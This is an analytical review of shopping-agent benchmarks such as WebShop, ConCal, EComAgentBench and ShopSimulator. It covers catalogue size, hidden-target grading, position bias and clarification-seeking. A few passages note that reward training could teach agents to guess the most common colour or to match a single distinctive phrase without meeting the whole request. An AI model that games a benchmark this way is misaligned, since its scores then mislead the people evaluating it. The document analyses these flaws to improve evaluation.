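The full catalogue takes a lot of memory, so many groups use a smaller one. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026), a study of how to correct failed agents, uses 100,000 products, and ConCal uses 1,000. The table lists the main differences, including two mentioned earlier, in HIPLAN and ExpeL.

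| Setting | Version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 1.18 million products | Yao and colleagues |
| Catalogue | 100,000 products | Liao and Liang |
| Catalogue | 1,000 products | ConCal, by Chen and colleagues |
| Instructions | Written by people | Yao and colleagues; Liao and Liang |
| Instructions | Generated by a program | ConCal, by Chen and colleagues |
| Step limit | 15 | VH-GPO, by Li and colleagues; ConCal |
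| Step limit | 25 | Liao and Liang |
| Step limit | 50 | ROLL, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues |
| Search results | Ten per page, up to 50 in total | Yao and colleagues |
| Search results | First page only | HIPLAN |
| Prices and price limits | Drawn at random from a range | The original environment, as the ExpeL paper describes it |
| Prices and price limits | Fixed at the average of the range | ExpeL |

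The size of the catalogue also limits how many human-written instructions are available. They cover only about 1% of the full catalogue. A random 100,000 products would have about 1,023 of them, close to the 1,021 that Liao and Liang use. A random 1,000 products would have only about ten, which is probably why the smallest version relies on instructions that a program builds from catalogue phrases.

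Step limits also affect scores. The human shopper who bought the "gingko light" pillow cover earned full marks in 17 actions, but would have scored zero with a limit of 15. People averaged 11.3 steps and in one case took 114.

### Why a small catalogue makes every cue stronger

Picking one product out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with 20.2 for the full catalogue. A phrase still fits the same share of products, but that share now contains far fewer products. The counts below assume that the smaller catalogues are random samples of the full one.

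| What the agent knows | Fits in 1.18 million | Fits in 100,000 | Fits in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very generic attribute (illustrative) | 295,000 | 25,000 | 250 |
| Average attribute | 5,500 | 470 | 5 |
| Product type, if there are 313 | 3,800 | 320 | 3 |
| Option label found on ten products in the full catalogue | 10 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

An agent that knows only the product type still has thousands of candidates in the full catalogue. In the smallest catalogue it has about three, based on the 313 sub-categories in Yang's appendix, or about nine, based on the 113 in the WebShop paper's main text. The words "blackout curtain" may therefore be enough to find the target in the smallest catalogue, without an odd stock code.

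Searching is also easier in the smaller catalogue. The search engine returns up to 50 products, which is 5% of a 1,000-product catalogue but only 0.004% of the full one. Almost any sensible query will therefore return the target in the smaller catalogue. In the full catalogue, the target was missing from the results more than half of the time when the query was the whole instruction.

A small catalogue contains fewer alternatives that would also earn full marks, which makes the task harder in one way. But an agent that can easily find the target doesn't need alternatives. It mainly has to click the right options, and a program-written instruction usually gives their labels word for word.

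Training and testing in the same small shop may also let the agent memorise products. In ConCal, Chen and colleagues keep the evaluation tasks separate from the training tasks, but both use the same 1,000 products. Training consists of 150 rounds of 16 tasks, with eight attempts per task. That makes 19,200 attempts, or about 19 per product, so by the end the agent has probably come across most of the products that the evaluation asks for.

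### Results from 2026

The table shows results from three 2026 training papers. The new one, *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), cuts off the agent's reasoning when it stops being productive and makes the agent redo turns that repeat earlier ones.

| Agent | Model | Task score | Success rate | Stated set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCal | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.92 | 85.16% | 1,000 products, program-written instructions, 15 steps |
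| T²PO | Qwen3-8B | 91.65 | 82.42% | WebShop described as having over 1.1 million products |
| T²PO | Qwen3-4B | 93.84 | 81.64% | As above |
| VH-GPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.81 | 79.69% | 15 steps, catalogue size not given |

ConCal has the highest success rate here, but the smaller T²PO agent has the highest task score, so the ranking depends on the measure. The gap between the two measures has also narrowed, from 33.7 points for the reward-trained agent of 2022 to 7.8 points for ConCal.

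Differences of a few points between these agents don't mean much. GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 71.61% of tasks in the VH-GPO paper and 75.00% in the ConCal paper. ConCal's evaluation has 128 episodes, so chance could move a single run's result by about six points either way. Chen and colleagues also picked the best of the last three saved versions of the agent by its success on the validation tasks, then reported success on those same tasks, which probably raises the figure a little.

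The gap between trained and untrained models is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o succeeds on 23.7% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 35.9% in the same table as ConCal, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds on 39.82% in T²PO's table. These models are now old, but they were much more capable than a 7B model in most respects.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro missed full marks, it averaged 0.10, and the other two averaged about the same. An unsuccessful purchase usually earns between 0.4 and 0.55, so roughly three quarters of these failures probably ended without a purchase. One of the main things training teaches may therefore be to finish the task by searching once or twice, choosing the options and buying before the steps run out. This skill is useful but has little to do with understanding vague requests.

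### Comparisons with the human experts

Papers often compare results like these with the 59.6% success rate of Yao and colleagues' human experts. The comparison is fair for the 2022 agents, which had the same catalogue and 500 human-written instructions as the experts.

ConCal's 85.16% can't be soundly compared with the human experts' 59.6%, because the two scores come from different versions of the test. The experts searched 1.18 million products, working from requests that sometimes left out options or contradicted the record. ConCal's agent searched 1,000 products, working from requests written by a program. People would very likely score well above 59.6% on that version too, but nobody has published a human result for it. On the original test, where even the Choice oracle succeeded at most 87.8% of the time, a score of 85% would be close to the limit of what the search engine and the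 grader allow. On the smaller test, it leaves room for improvement.

The VH-GPO and ROLL papers don't specify the catalogue size or who wrote the instructions, so their figures can't support a claim about human performance either. VH-GPO's step limit and its results for older methods are close to ConCal's, which suggests it used a similar small shop.

T²PO is less clear about which version it used. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe the full environment, with 1.1 million products and 12,000 instructions, but papers commonly introduce WebShop this way whichever version they run. Their figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also identical to those in ConCal, which took them from earlier publications. If those figures are a fair comparison for both papers' agents, both papers probably used the small catalogue. The comparison with human experts would be sound only if T²PO's agents used the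 full catalogue and the original 500 test instructions.

Liao and Liang's version is closer to the original, with human-written requests and 100,000 products. Their agents rarely earned full marks, so they used the average reward as their main measure. But the agents whose failures they studied had no training on WebShop, so the contrast with ConCal's 85.16% doesn't show how much harder the larger catalogue is. The best agents of late 2026 may well beat the human experts on the original test, but someone would have to run them on it to show that.

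## When the request leaves out what the user wants

When an instruction omits something the shopper wants, even an agent that reads every word has to guess or ask. Which of the two scores better depends on the grader's rules.

### A shirt in five colours

Suppose a shopper asks for a medium cotton shirt for under 40 dollars, and the shop has one suitable shirt, in five colours. The shopper wants blue but doesn't say so. A WebShop-style record would list four requirements (cotton, medium, blue and the price limit), each worth a quarter of the reward. An agent that picks a colour at random is right one time in five and earns 0.75 the rest of the time, so

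expected reward = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80

If five colours fit the request but the grader accepts only blue, an agent that picks a colour at random succeeds only 20% of the time. A more capable agent would do no better, because nothing in the request indicates that the user wants blue. A grader that accepts every valid colour would give full marks for any of the five.

| Grader | Agent guesses | Agent asks first |
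|---|---|---|
| Hidden target, average reward | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hidden target, success rate | 20% | 100% |
| Whole valid set, average reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole valid set, success rate | 100% | 100% |

The hidden-target grader counts a reasonable guess as a failure, which is a different fault from rejecting a product that satisfies a complete request. Under the valid-set grader, agents gain nothing by asking the user questions, and asking can lower their score if questions use up steps. WebShop has a hidden target and doesn't let agents ask questions, so they can only guess.

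An agent can also raise its score by guessing better, without improving at shopping. If 40% of the target shirts are black, an agent that always clicks black gets the color right 40% of the time, and training on the reward could teach it to do that.

Real shoppers sometimes care about the colour and sometimes don't. Let w be the chance that the shopper cares, k the number of equally likely colours, L the loss from a wrong colour, and c the cost of a question. Then

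gain from asking = w × (1 − 1/k) × L − c

A hidden-target grader in effect sets w to 1, and a valid-set grader sets it to 0. With five colours, w at 0.5 and a loss L of 0.25, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is below 0.10. If the wrong colour makes the shirt useless to the shopper, L is 1 and the limit rises to 0.40. If only one shopper in ten cares about the colour and L is 0.25, the limit is 0.02, and the agent should probably pick a shirt without asking.

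### What agents buy when the request is silent

If the agent doesn't ask what the user wants, its choice has to depend on something other than the request. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured what influences that choice, using a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. The prompt told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should use its judgement about what would suit a typical person.

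The group created 500 random scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste and office lamps. In each scenario they shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Because the changes were random, they could separate the effect of each change on what the agents bought from the effect of product quality.

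They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, in which every feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. If a feature has coefficient b, it multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^b, so a product with a chance p of being the agent's choice moves to

new chance = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

The table gives the new chance for a product that starts at 10%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient in the top row is 1.224, which multiplies the odds by 3.4 and raises the chance from 10% to 27.4%. The group reported the figures for labels and ratings, and the others are calculated from their coefficients.

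| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

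When a shopper has expressed no preference, it is sensible to choose by price, ratings and reviews. Position was random in this shop, so it was not a sensible basis for choosing. Yet for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 also favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. In a real shop the top result is often the most relevant, so some preference for it may be reasonable.

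The same models did much better in separate tests where the prompt named a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that product, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only in the colour test, 3.8% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, but position still had some effect.

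Newer studies suggest that the size of the position effect depends heavily on the model and its settings. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found position effects mainly at lower reasoning effort and suggests that the attributes on display may matter more than placement. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, found that hotels in the lower slots lost only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points compared with the first slot, averaged over all the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, favoured the first slot by about 26 points.

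Position also seems to matter more when the agent has little other reason to prefer one product. The shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of trials where the other signals were weak. The trials seem to have offered two products each, so an unbiased agent would have chosen the first in half of them.

These habits can affect a benchmark score when the instruction leaves out a preference. If the shop lists the blue shirt first, an agent that favours the first option will get the colour right without knowing anything about the shopper. The same habit lowers its score if blue comes last.

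### Letting the agent ask

ChatShop was an early attempt to let agents ask the user questions in WebShop. Chen and colleagues first showed how little exploration the original instructions require. They pasted each instruction into the search engine and found a full-reward product among the 50 results 86.8% of the time, close to the higher of the two published success rates for the Choice oracle (85.4%). A small ranking model then picked a full-reward product on 78.3% of the development tasks, not counting the choice of options.

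The group therefore used GPT-3.5 to shorten 1,500 instructions to little more than the product type. This cut their average length from 15.1 words to 2.3, not counting common words such as "the". The agent also had the budget and could ask a simulated shopper up to five questions. The shopper was a language model that had the target product's title, attributes and options and gave very short answers. The grader still used WebShop's reward.

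| What the agent had | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction, no questions | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Short instruction, no questions | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Short instruction, could ask if it chose | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| As above, with written reasoning before each action | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Had to alternate questions and searches, with written reasoning | 68.2 | 68.1 |

Allowing the agents to ask questions made almost no difference, because they tended to buy on partial information. They did much better when the prompt required them to reason first or to use all five questions, but they still scored well below their results with the full instruction. These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The scores of 43.4 and 48.8 without questions show how much partial credit an agent can get with almost no information about what the shopper wants.

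Chen and colleagues compared the simulated shopper with eight people playing the same role. GPT-4 averaged 62.8 with the simulated shopper and 63.4 with people, so the two were about equally difficult. But their answers differed in one exchange, where the target was a shirt in "lt lavender 012 (pink)" and the agent asked whether the shopper preferred a V-neck or a crew neck. The person said they didn't know. The simulated shopper, which had the product's record, replied that it wanted a point collar.

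WebShop-Clarification tests whether agents notice that an instruction is missing details. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed attribute words such as "leather" and option clauses such as "with color: black" from about half the tasks, leaving the product type and price limit. The agent could ask for clarification at any step. If it asked on a shortened task, it received the full original instruction and continued.

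The score treats each request for clarification as a prediction that the task is underspecified. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that came on shortened tasks, and recall is the share of shortened tasks on which it asked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Matsnev compared three prompts. Two had the agent report a single confidence score at each step, and one of these also kept past scores in the agent's memory. The third, Matsnev's own method, had the agent separately rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and ask the user a question if the rating was 0.5 or higher. The table shows the results for the third prompt, with the F1 for the simplest prompt in the last column.

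| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success rate | F1, simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.694 | 0.829 | 0.756 | 19.0% | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.614 | 8.0% | 0.116 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 6.4% | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.250 | 4.4% | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.267 | 0.105 | 0.151 | 13.6% | 0.125 |

Matsnev's prompt improved F1 for every model, but only GLM-4.7 beat the F1 of about 0.67 that an agent would get by asking on every task. Such an agent would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5.

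GPT-5.1 did worse than chance. Its published rates are consistent with 4 requests on 38 shortened tasks and 11 on 43 complete ones, so it asked more often when nothing had been removed. This may be because "complete" means only that Matsnev didn't shorten the instruction, which could still contain a generic attribute like "easy to use". An agent that asks what the shopper means by such a phrase loses precision. The agent may also have asked for help when it couldn't find a suitable product.

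Asking good questions didn't guarantee a successful purchase either. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 24.5% with the simplest prompt to 13.6% with Matsnev's. Matsnev argues that the extra instructions cause "capability dilution", taking up reasoning the agent needs for shopping. With at most 100 tasks per result, chance could account for much of that drop, but average success across all the models and benchmarks also fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

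### Satisfying requirements the agent never learned

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) has 662 tasks built from a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products. Each task has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the query, two are in a profile that the agent can open, and two are details the agent learns only by asking. A program answers the agent's questions by looking for keywords, so the same question always gets the same reply. A purchase counts as correct if it is the target product or if a language model judges that it meets every requirement.

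| Model | Questions per task | Query requirements met | Profile requirements met | Requirements behind questions met | Correct purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 19.5% |

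Every model met more of the visible requirements than the hidden ones, and Du and colleagues conclude that hidden intent is harder. But Claude Opus 4.6 asked only 0.3 questions per task and still met 68.6% of the requirements that users reveal only when asked. If each question reveals at most one requirement, its questions could have revealed no more than about 15% of them.

This is probably because, as with attributes in WebShop, an agent that finds the target from the query also gets credit for the hidden requirements. Of the 1,838 correct purchases by the study's seven models, 95.5% were the exact target.

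In the paper's worked example, the shopper wants a wireless charger that is compatible with a "Google LG Nexus4" and runs on the "2-COIN operating system", a nonsensical entry copied from the catalogue. The query also lists special features in the catalogue's exact words. GPT-5.4 asked five questions, and only the last one revealed anything, a minimum rating of 3.5 stars. It never learned that the shopper also wanted a USB connection, but the product it found met that requirement too.

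That query is over-specific in the same way as a WebShop request for "lemon2lop5557". Its hidden requirements also exclude few products, since most wireless phone chargers work with smartphones and connect by USB. A test of the value of asking the shopper questions would need a query that fits several products, which differ in what the shopper hasn't yet mentioned. The researchers could also report how often an agent met a hidden requirement without having learned of it.

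### Needs that change

In the tests so far, the shopper's requirements stay fixed. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who reveal their needs gradually, reject suggestions and change their minds. One customer with a small flat starts by asking for something useful for the kitchen. They later mention the lack of space, turn down an oversized appliance, change the budget and ask for a set of compatible products.

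A language model plays the customer, and another judges whether the conversation ended in a purchase decision that fits the customer's needs and the catalogue. The agent doesn't have to find one particular target. On 150 conversations that people also scored, the judge's scores matched the human scores 88% to 97% of the time, depending on what it was judging.

GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of conversations, and the seven general-purpose models averaged 54%. On a scale from 0 to 2, the seven averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions but only 0.78 for keeping track of what the customer had said and 0.67 for updating requirements. When customers gave up early, the clarification score was slightly lower than in other conversations (1.25 against 1.43), while the tracking score was much lower (0.23 against 0.98).

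Yang and colleagues conclude that agents drive customers away more by losing track of the conversation than by asking poor questions. The comparison can't establish the cause, because a judge shown that a customer left may rate the agent's earlier conversation lower for that reason. Still, it suggests that a benchmark should check whether agents use the answers they get, as well as whether they ask.

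### Missing goals and missing rules

The effect of missing information also depends on what kind of information it is. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this outside shopping, on 48 computer tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the rules are either ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

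The grader always used the full version, so this is hidden-target scoring. It checked separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it obeyed the rules. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the rules were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73.0 points. Unclear context mainly increased token use, by about 66,600 tokens (word fragments) per run. In all three areas, success was lower when the information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

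The result for rules shows the problem with hidden-target scoring most clearly. In one scheduling task, the incomplete version leaves out a ban on opening certain files, but the grader still penalises an agent that opens them. The agent couldn't have known from the request that the user didn't want those files opened.

Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full task:

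estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is the result of the run, and F is the average on the full version. By this estimate, answering agents' questions would mostly help them finish incomplete work and leave most of the rule violations in place. The estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that one question recovers everything that was missing.

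An agent can usually tell when a request leaves out the goal, but a request that leaves out a rule still looks complete. In a shop, if someone asks only for "a present", the agent has an obvious reason to ask for more detail. If someone who is allergic to wool asks for a jumper without mentioning the allergy, the agent would have to think of asking about allergies.

### Shoppers who don't know yet

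Most of these tests assume that the shopper knows the answer to any sensible question. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that real shoppers often form their preferences while shopping. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, so asking for a preferred depth is useless. The agent first has to explain why lug depth matters or show some examples.

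Product features can be divided into three types, a distinction borrowed from economics. Shoppers can state a preference for a "search" feature, such as size, as soon as they are asked. For an "experience" feature, they need to see examples before they can state a preference. For a "credence" feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, they need an explanation first.

In one test, none of 25 people could state a preference on all ten features of a sweater without help, and the features they needed help with varied from person to person. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. These results are good evidence that people commonly need help, though they may not stand by the preferences they state.

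Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with simulated shoppers who know few of their preferences at the start, about 4 of 37 on average in the clothing tasks. The agent has up to five turns to ask questions, explain and show examples. It then recommends five products, and the shopper chooses among them using only the preferences formed so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when it had all the preferences at the start. After a conversation, its accuracy was only 27.6%, and none of the five models got above 56% in clothing, films or books.

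The drop shows that finding the product isn't the main difficulty. But CoShop still has a hidden target, and the shopper's preferences are the target's features, which the shopper reveals one at a time in conversation. A real person who learns about fabrics might choose a different sweater and be just as happy with it, but CoShop would count that as a failure. As the authors acknowledge, the simulated shoppers are also easier to help than real ones in some ways, because one good explanation is always enough and they never change their minds.

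The objection applies most strongly to ChatShop, which also acknowledges that it is unrealistic for its shopper to know the target. It applies less to requests that omit a shoe size, which most adults can supply at once. A test that uses only such requests can show whether an agent notices an obvious gap, but not whether it can help someone decide.

### Is "easy to use" a bad request?

People do ask shops for things that are easy to use, so the phrase is realistic. It is close to what Saracay and colleagues call an experience feature, because a shopper may recognise an easy tin opener when they try one but be unable to describe it beforehand. An agent could help by asking what the shopper finds difficult or by showing two different designs.

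In WebShop, though, it is a poor instruction. The worker usually took the phrase from a list of tags, so there may be no shopper with a particular difficulty in mind. If the agent asked what "easy" means, a simulated shopper working from the same record would have no more information to give. A better grader alone wouldn't solve this, because the record lacks the information it would need.

A better test would have shoppers with different needs make the same request. One might have weak hands and need an opener that doesn't take much grip. Another might want one that leaves no sharp edges, and a third might be happy with any ordinary opener. The grader would check the first two purchases against those shoppers' needs, which each shopper would reveal if the agent asked a relevant question. It would accept any valid opener for the third shopper, but deduct a little for unnecessary questions.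 An agent that always asks and one that never asks would both lose marks.

Customer reviews could provide better evidence of ease of use than the seller's description. EComAgentBench already has requirements that a product's reviews mention something specific, such as a charger working both upright and flat. Agents met these requirements less often than any other type, between 33.7% and 67.4% of the time depending on the model. Du and colleagues checked 104 failures in which the agent had found some reviews of its chosen product, and those reviews contained text supporting the requirement in only 28. Grading "easy to use" would therefore require products with enough relevant reviews, or people to try the products.

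How much an agent should ask depends on w, the chance that the shopper has something specific in mind, and none of these benchmarks measures w for "easy to use". Researchers could estimate it by showing several suitable products to people who have just made such a request and asking whether they would accept every one. If nearly everyone would, valid-set scoring is fair and the agent should buy any of the products. If many would refuse some of them, the phrase stands for a requirement that the shopper hasn't stated, and the agent should ask.

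## Benchmarks that write and grade requests differently

Seven shopping benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 changed the request, the grader or both. Some still score each purchase against one hidden target, as WebShop does. Others accept any product that fits the request, or grade the agent's advice rather than its choice of product. The benchmarks differ too much to rank by score, and many of the models they tested are now old, so their designs matter more here than their results.

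### Where the requests come from

*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from product records, as WebShop did, but uses the language model GPT-4.1 to write the requests. It samples products from about 2.7 million listings on Lazada, a shopping site in Southeast Asia, and gives the model fields such as the title, attributes and delivery services. Some requests are for a single product, while others need outside knowledge, a shop that sells several items, or the right use of a voucher. The paper describes no check on how many products fit a request.

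Writing requests from records can produce requirements that no user would state. One request is for men's sandals in "color twist". Another is for jeans that cost more than 114 Philippine pesos, though few people set a minimum price for jeans. GPT-4.1 handled the sandals request sensibly. It searched for men's sandals on sale, opened all ten results, found none in "twist" and recommended a black pair that it judged to meet the other requirements. The benchmark counted this as a failure. An agent that had searched for "twist" might have found the target.

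In *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators wrote requests for products from the Chinese site Taobao, under stricter rules than WebShop's. They had to avoid copying the title or its main keywords and use synonyms or everyday descriptions instead. They then checked that no similar product fully met the request. The experiments use a catalogue of about 24,000 products, with roughly 120 similar items in each of the smallest categories. An agent that knows which of these categories a product is in still needs about 6.9 bits of information to identify it, compared with 1.6 bits in a 1,000-product version of WebShop with three products per type.

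One ShopSimulator product is a pair of badminton shoes with options such as "SHB510WCR White/Blue (Wide last)". The annotator wrote a request for wide-last shoes in blue and white, without the stock code. Leaving out the code is probably the most useful change anyone has made against single-cue matching, and it needs no new grader. But the attributes (genuine, unisex, cushioned and hard-wearing) are as vague as WebShop's. The request may also fit more than one option, even after a check that it fits only one product, because the same shoes come in "SHB610WCR White/Navy (Wide last)", which many people would call blue and white too.

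In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made requests harder in stages. They took 50 shopping queries from two earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a new query from each. The model then extended the queries over five rounds, each adding a product attribute, a filter such as a rating of at least 4.5 stars, or a sorting preference such as lowest price first. They chose 150 of the resulting 600 queries and checked by hand that each had an answer on the live shopping site. DeepShop's queries average 62 tokens, compared with 18 for WebShop. Few shoppers would put a minimum rating, a minimum number of reviews, a delivery rule and a sorting order into one request.

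In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a program to check the tasks. They generate working copies of online shops and write tasks from each copy's data. The program issues a task such as filtering a winter collection by colour only if at least one product in that collection has the colour. A language model writes the longer tasks, and the program checks them for products and filters that don't exist. It sends faulty tasks back for up to two rounds of repair.

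Many of ShopGym's tasks read like directions. In one, the agent must go to the knives collection, filter by colour or sort by price, pick any chef's knife in any colour, and stop before the checkout. The valid set is large but explicit, so the agent has little to interpret. Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't yet cover requests such as "you value quality", where several outcomes could be reasonable.

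Two benchmarks start from real shoppers. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews. GPT-5-mini turned each customer's purchases and reviews into a profile, a query and a checklist of requirements. The checklist covers brands, price, reviews, function, appearance, and delivery or seller. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 real requests that experts picked for being complicated or unclear. In one request, the shopper can take only a single bag, the hospital's packing list and the feeding plan are unknown, and the deadline for a gift has already passed.

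*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) has the most controlled design. A program fills a hidden shopping cart from a catalogue of 10,000 products and decides in advance when the customer will first ask for each item. A language model then plays the customer. Every item is in stock, so any agent that reports no match has failed to find an available product.

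| Benchmark | Check that the request can be met | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| ShoppingBench | None described | A product with the target's features, a similar title and a price in its range |
| ShopSimulator | People check that only one product fits | The target, or a product that matches its record |
| DeepShop | People check that an answer exists | Any product that meets every part of the query |
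| ShopGym | A program checks that the products and filters exist | Often any product in a collection |
| AgenticShop | None described | No single answer; meeting more of the checklist earns more marks |
| CARTBench | Experts select the cases and review the criteria | Any advice that the product records support |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | A program uses only items in stock | The exact cart |

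### One target or any product that fits

A hidden target makes grading simple, but it keeps WebShop's shortcut, because an agent can get full marks however it finds the target. ShopSimulator's uniqueness check solves a different problem. It confirms that no other product fits, so the grader can't reject a good alternative. The annotators must have relied on the definite requirements for this check, since vague ones rule out few products. For example, when an agent searched for the badminton shoes, 19 of the 20 titles on the first page mentioned cushioning, though the query included that word.

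Accepting every valid product is fairer to the agent and the shopper, but it doesn't prevent single-cue matching either. The product with the odd label is still valid, so an agent can find it by that label and ignore the rest of the request.

DeepShop's sorting preferences do more to block the shortcut. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest tent with at least 4.5 stars and free delivery. Of 40 tents, 12 have the rating, and 5 of those also have free delivery. If price is unrelated to both, an agent that buys the cheapest tent overall is right 5 times in 40, or 12.5% of the time. An agent that checks the rating but forgets delivery is right 5 times in 12, or 42%. No single phrase in the request identifies the answer, so the agent has to use the whole request. The method could work in other shops, but only with requirements that a shop can filter by. A shop can't filter by "easy to use", and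 a high customer rating is only a rough substitute.

On a live site, the cheapest tent may change overnight. Lyu and colleagues checked that answers existed when they built the benchmark, but a later agent faces different stock and prices. ShopGym's copies avoid this problem. To test whether the copies give the same results as live shops, Savadikar and colleagues copied three shops using real product data. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.7% of tasks in the live shops and 72.4% in the copies, and the same types of task were hard for it in both (a correlation of 0.954).

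Individual results were less stable. In 26.8% of matched runs, the agent succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the figure would be about 40%, so the copies preserve some of what makes a task hard. The agent's randomness must account for part of the 26.8%, but measuring how much would require repeated runs in the same shop. The copies therefore look reliable for comparing averages but less reliable for studying a single request.

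AgenticShop provides some direct evidence on distinctive phrases. Kim and colleagues gave agents either the exact title of a product the customer had bought or a description of its main features. They measured how often the agent found a product of the right brand and type and, separately, what share of the customer's checklist its recommendations met.

| System | Request | Found the right brand and type | Checklist score |
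|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 Search | Exact title | 86% | 37.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Search | Main features | 50% | 36.4 |
| SeeAct, a web-browsing agent | Exact title | 88% | 37.1 |
| SeeAct, a web-browsing agent | Main features | 48% | 36.3 |

The title made agents far more likely to find the product but added only about one point to the checklist score. Finding the target earns very few marks here, unlike in WebShop, where it earns most of them, so a distinctive phrase raises the score much less.

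The low scores are also slightly suspicious because the customer chose to buy the named product, so it ought to meet a good part of their checklist. Broken links explain some of the shortfall, since about 30% of Claude's recommendations and 33% of SeeAct's led to missing or irrelevant pages. The checklists may also include requirements the customer never asked for. Scoring each customer's own favourite purchases would show how high a good recommendation can score.

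### Adding up marks or requiring everything

ShoppingBench has both kinds of score. For a single product, Wang and colleagues calculate

relevance = (title match + price match + matched features) / (2 + number of features)

The title match is 1 if the similarity between the titles of the recommended and target products is at least 0.5, and the price match is 1 if the price is within the target's range. The agent succeeds only if relevance is 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 83.6% for relevance on these requests but succeeded on 59.6%. Its success rate across all four kinds of request was 48.2%.

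Wang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many failures are partial mismatches. In the 60 GPT-4.1 failures they examined, missing or mismatched attributes were the most common type. However, near misses can't explain all the failures. A request with four features has six marks, so a product that misses one feature earns five of the six, or 0.83. GPT-4.1's failures on single-product requests averaged 0.59, so some must have been much further off.

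ShopSimulator keeps WebShop's reward as its "loose" score and adds a strict one that multiplies the parts:

strict reward = type factor × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price check

If an agent buys a product of the right type that matches both attributes, one of two options and the price limit, the loose reward is 4/5, or 0.80, and the strict reward is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.50. If the agent gets both options wrong, the loose reward falls to 0.60 and the strict reward to zero. Wang and colleagues report in ShopSimulator that GPT-5 averaged 59.5 on the loose score and 36.6 on the strict one, and fully succeeded on 32.7% of tasks.

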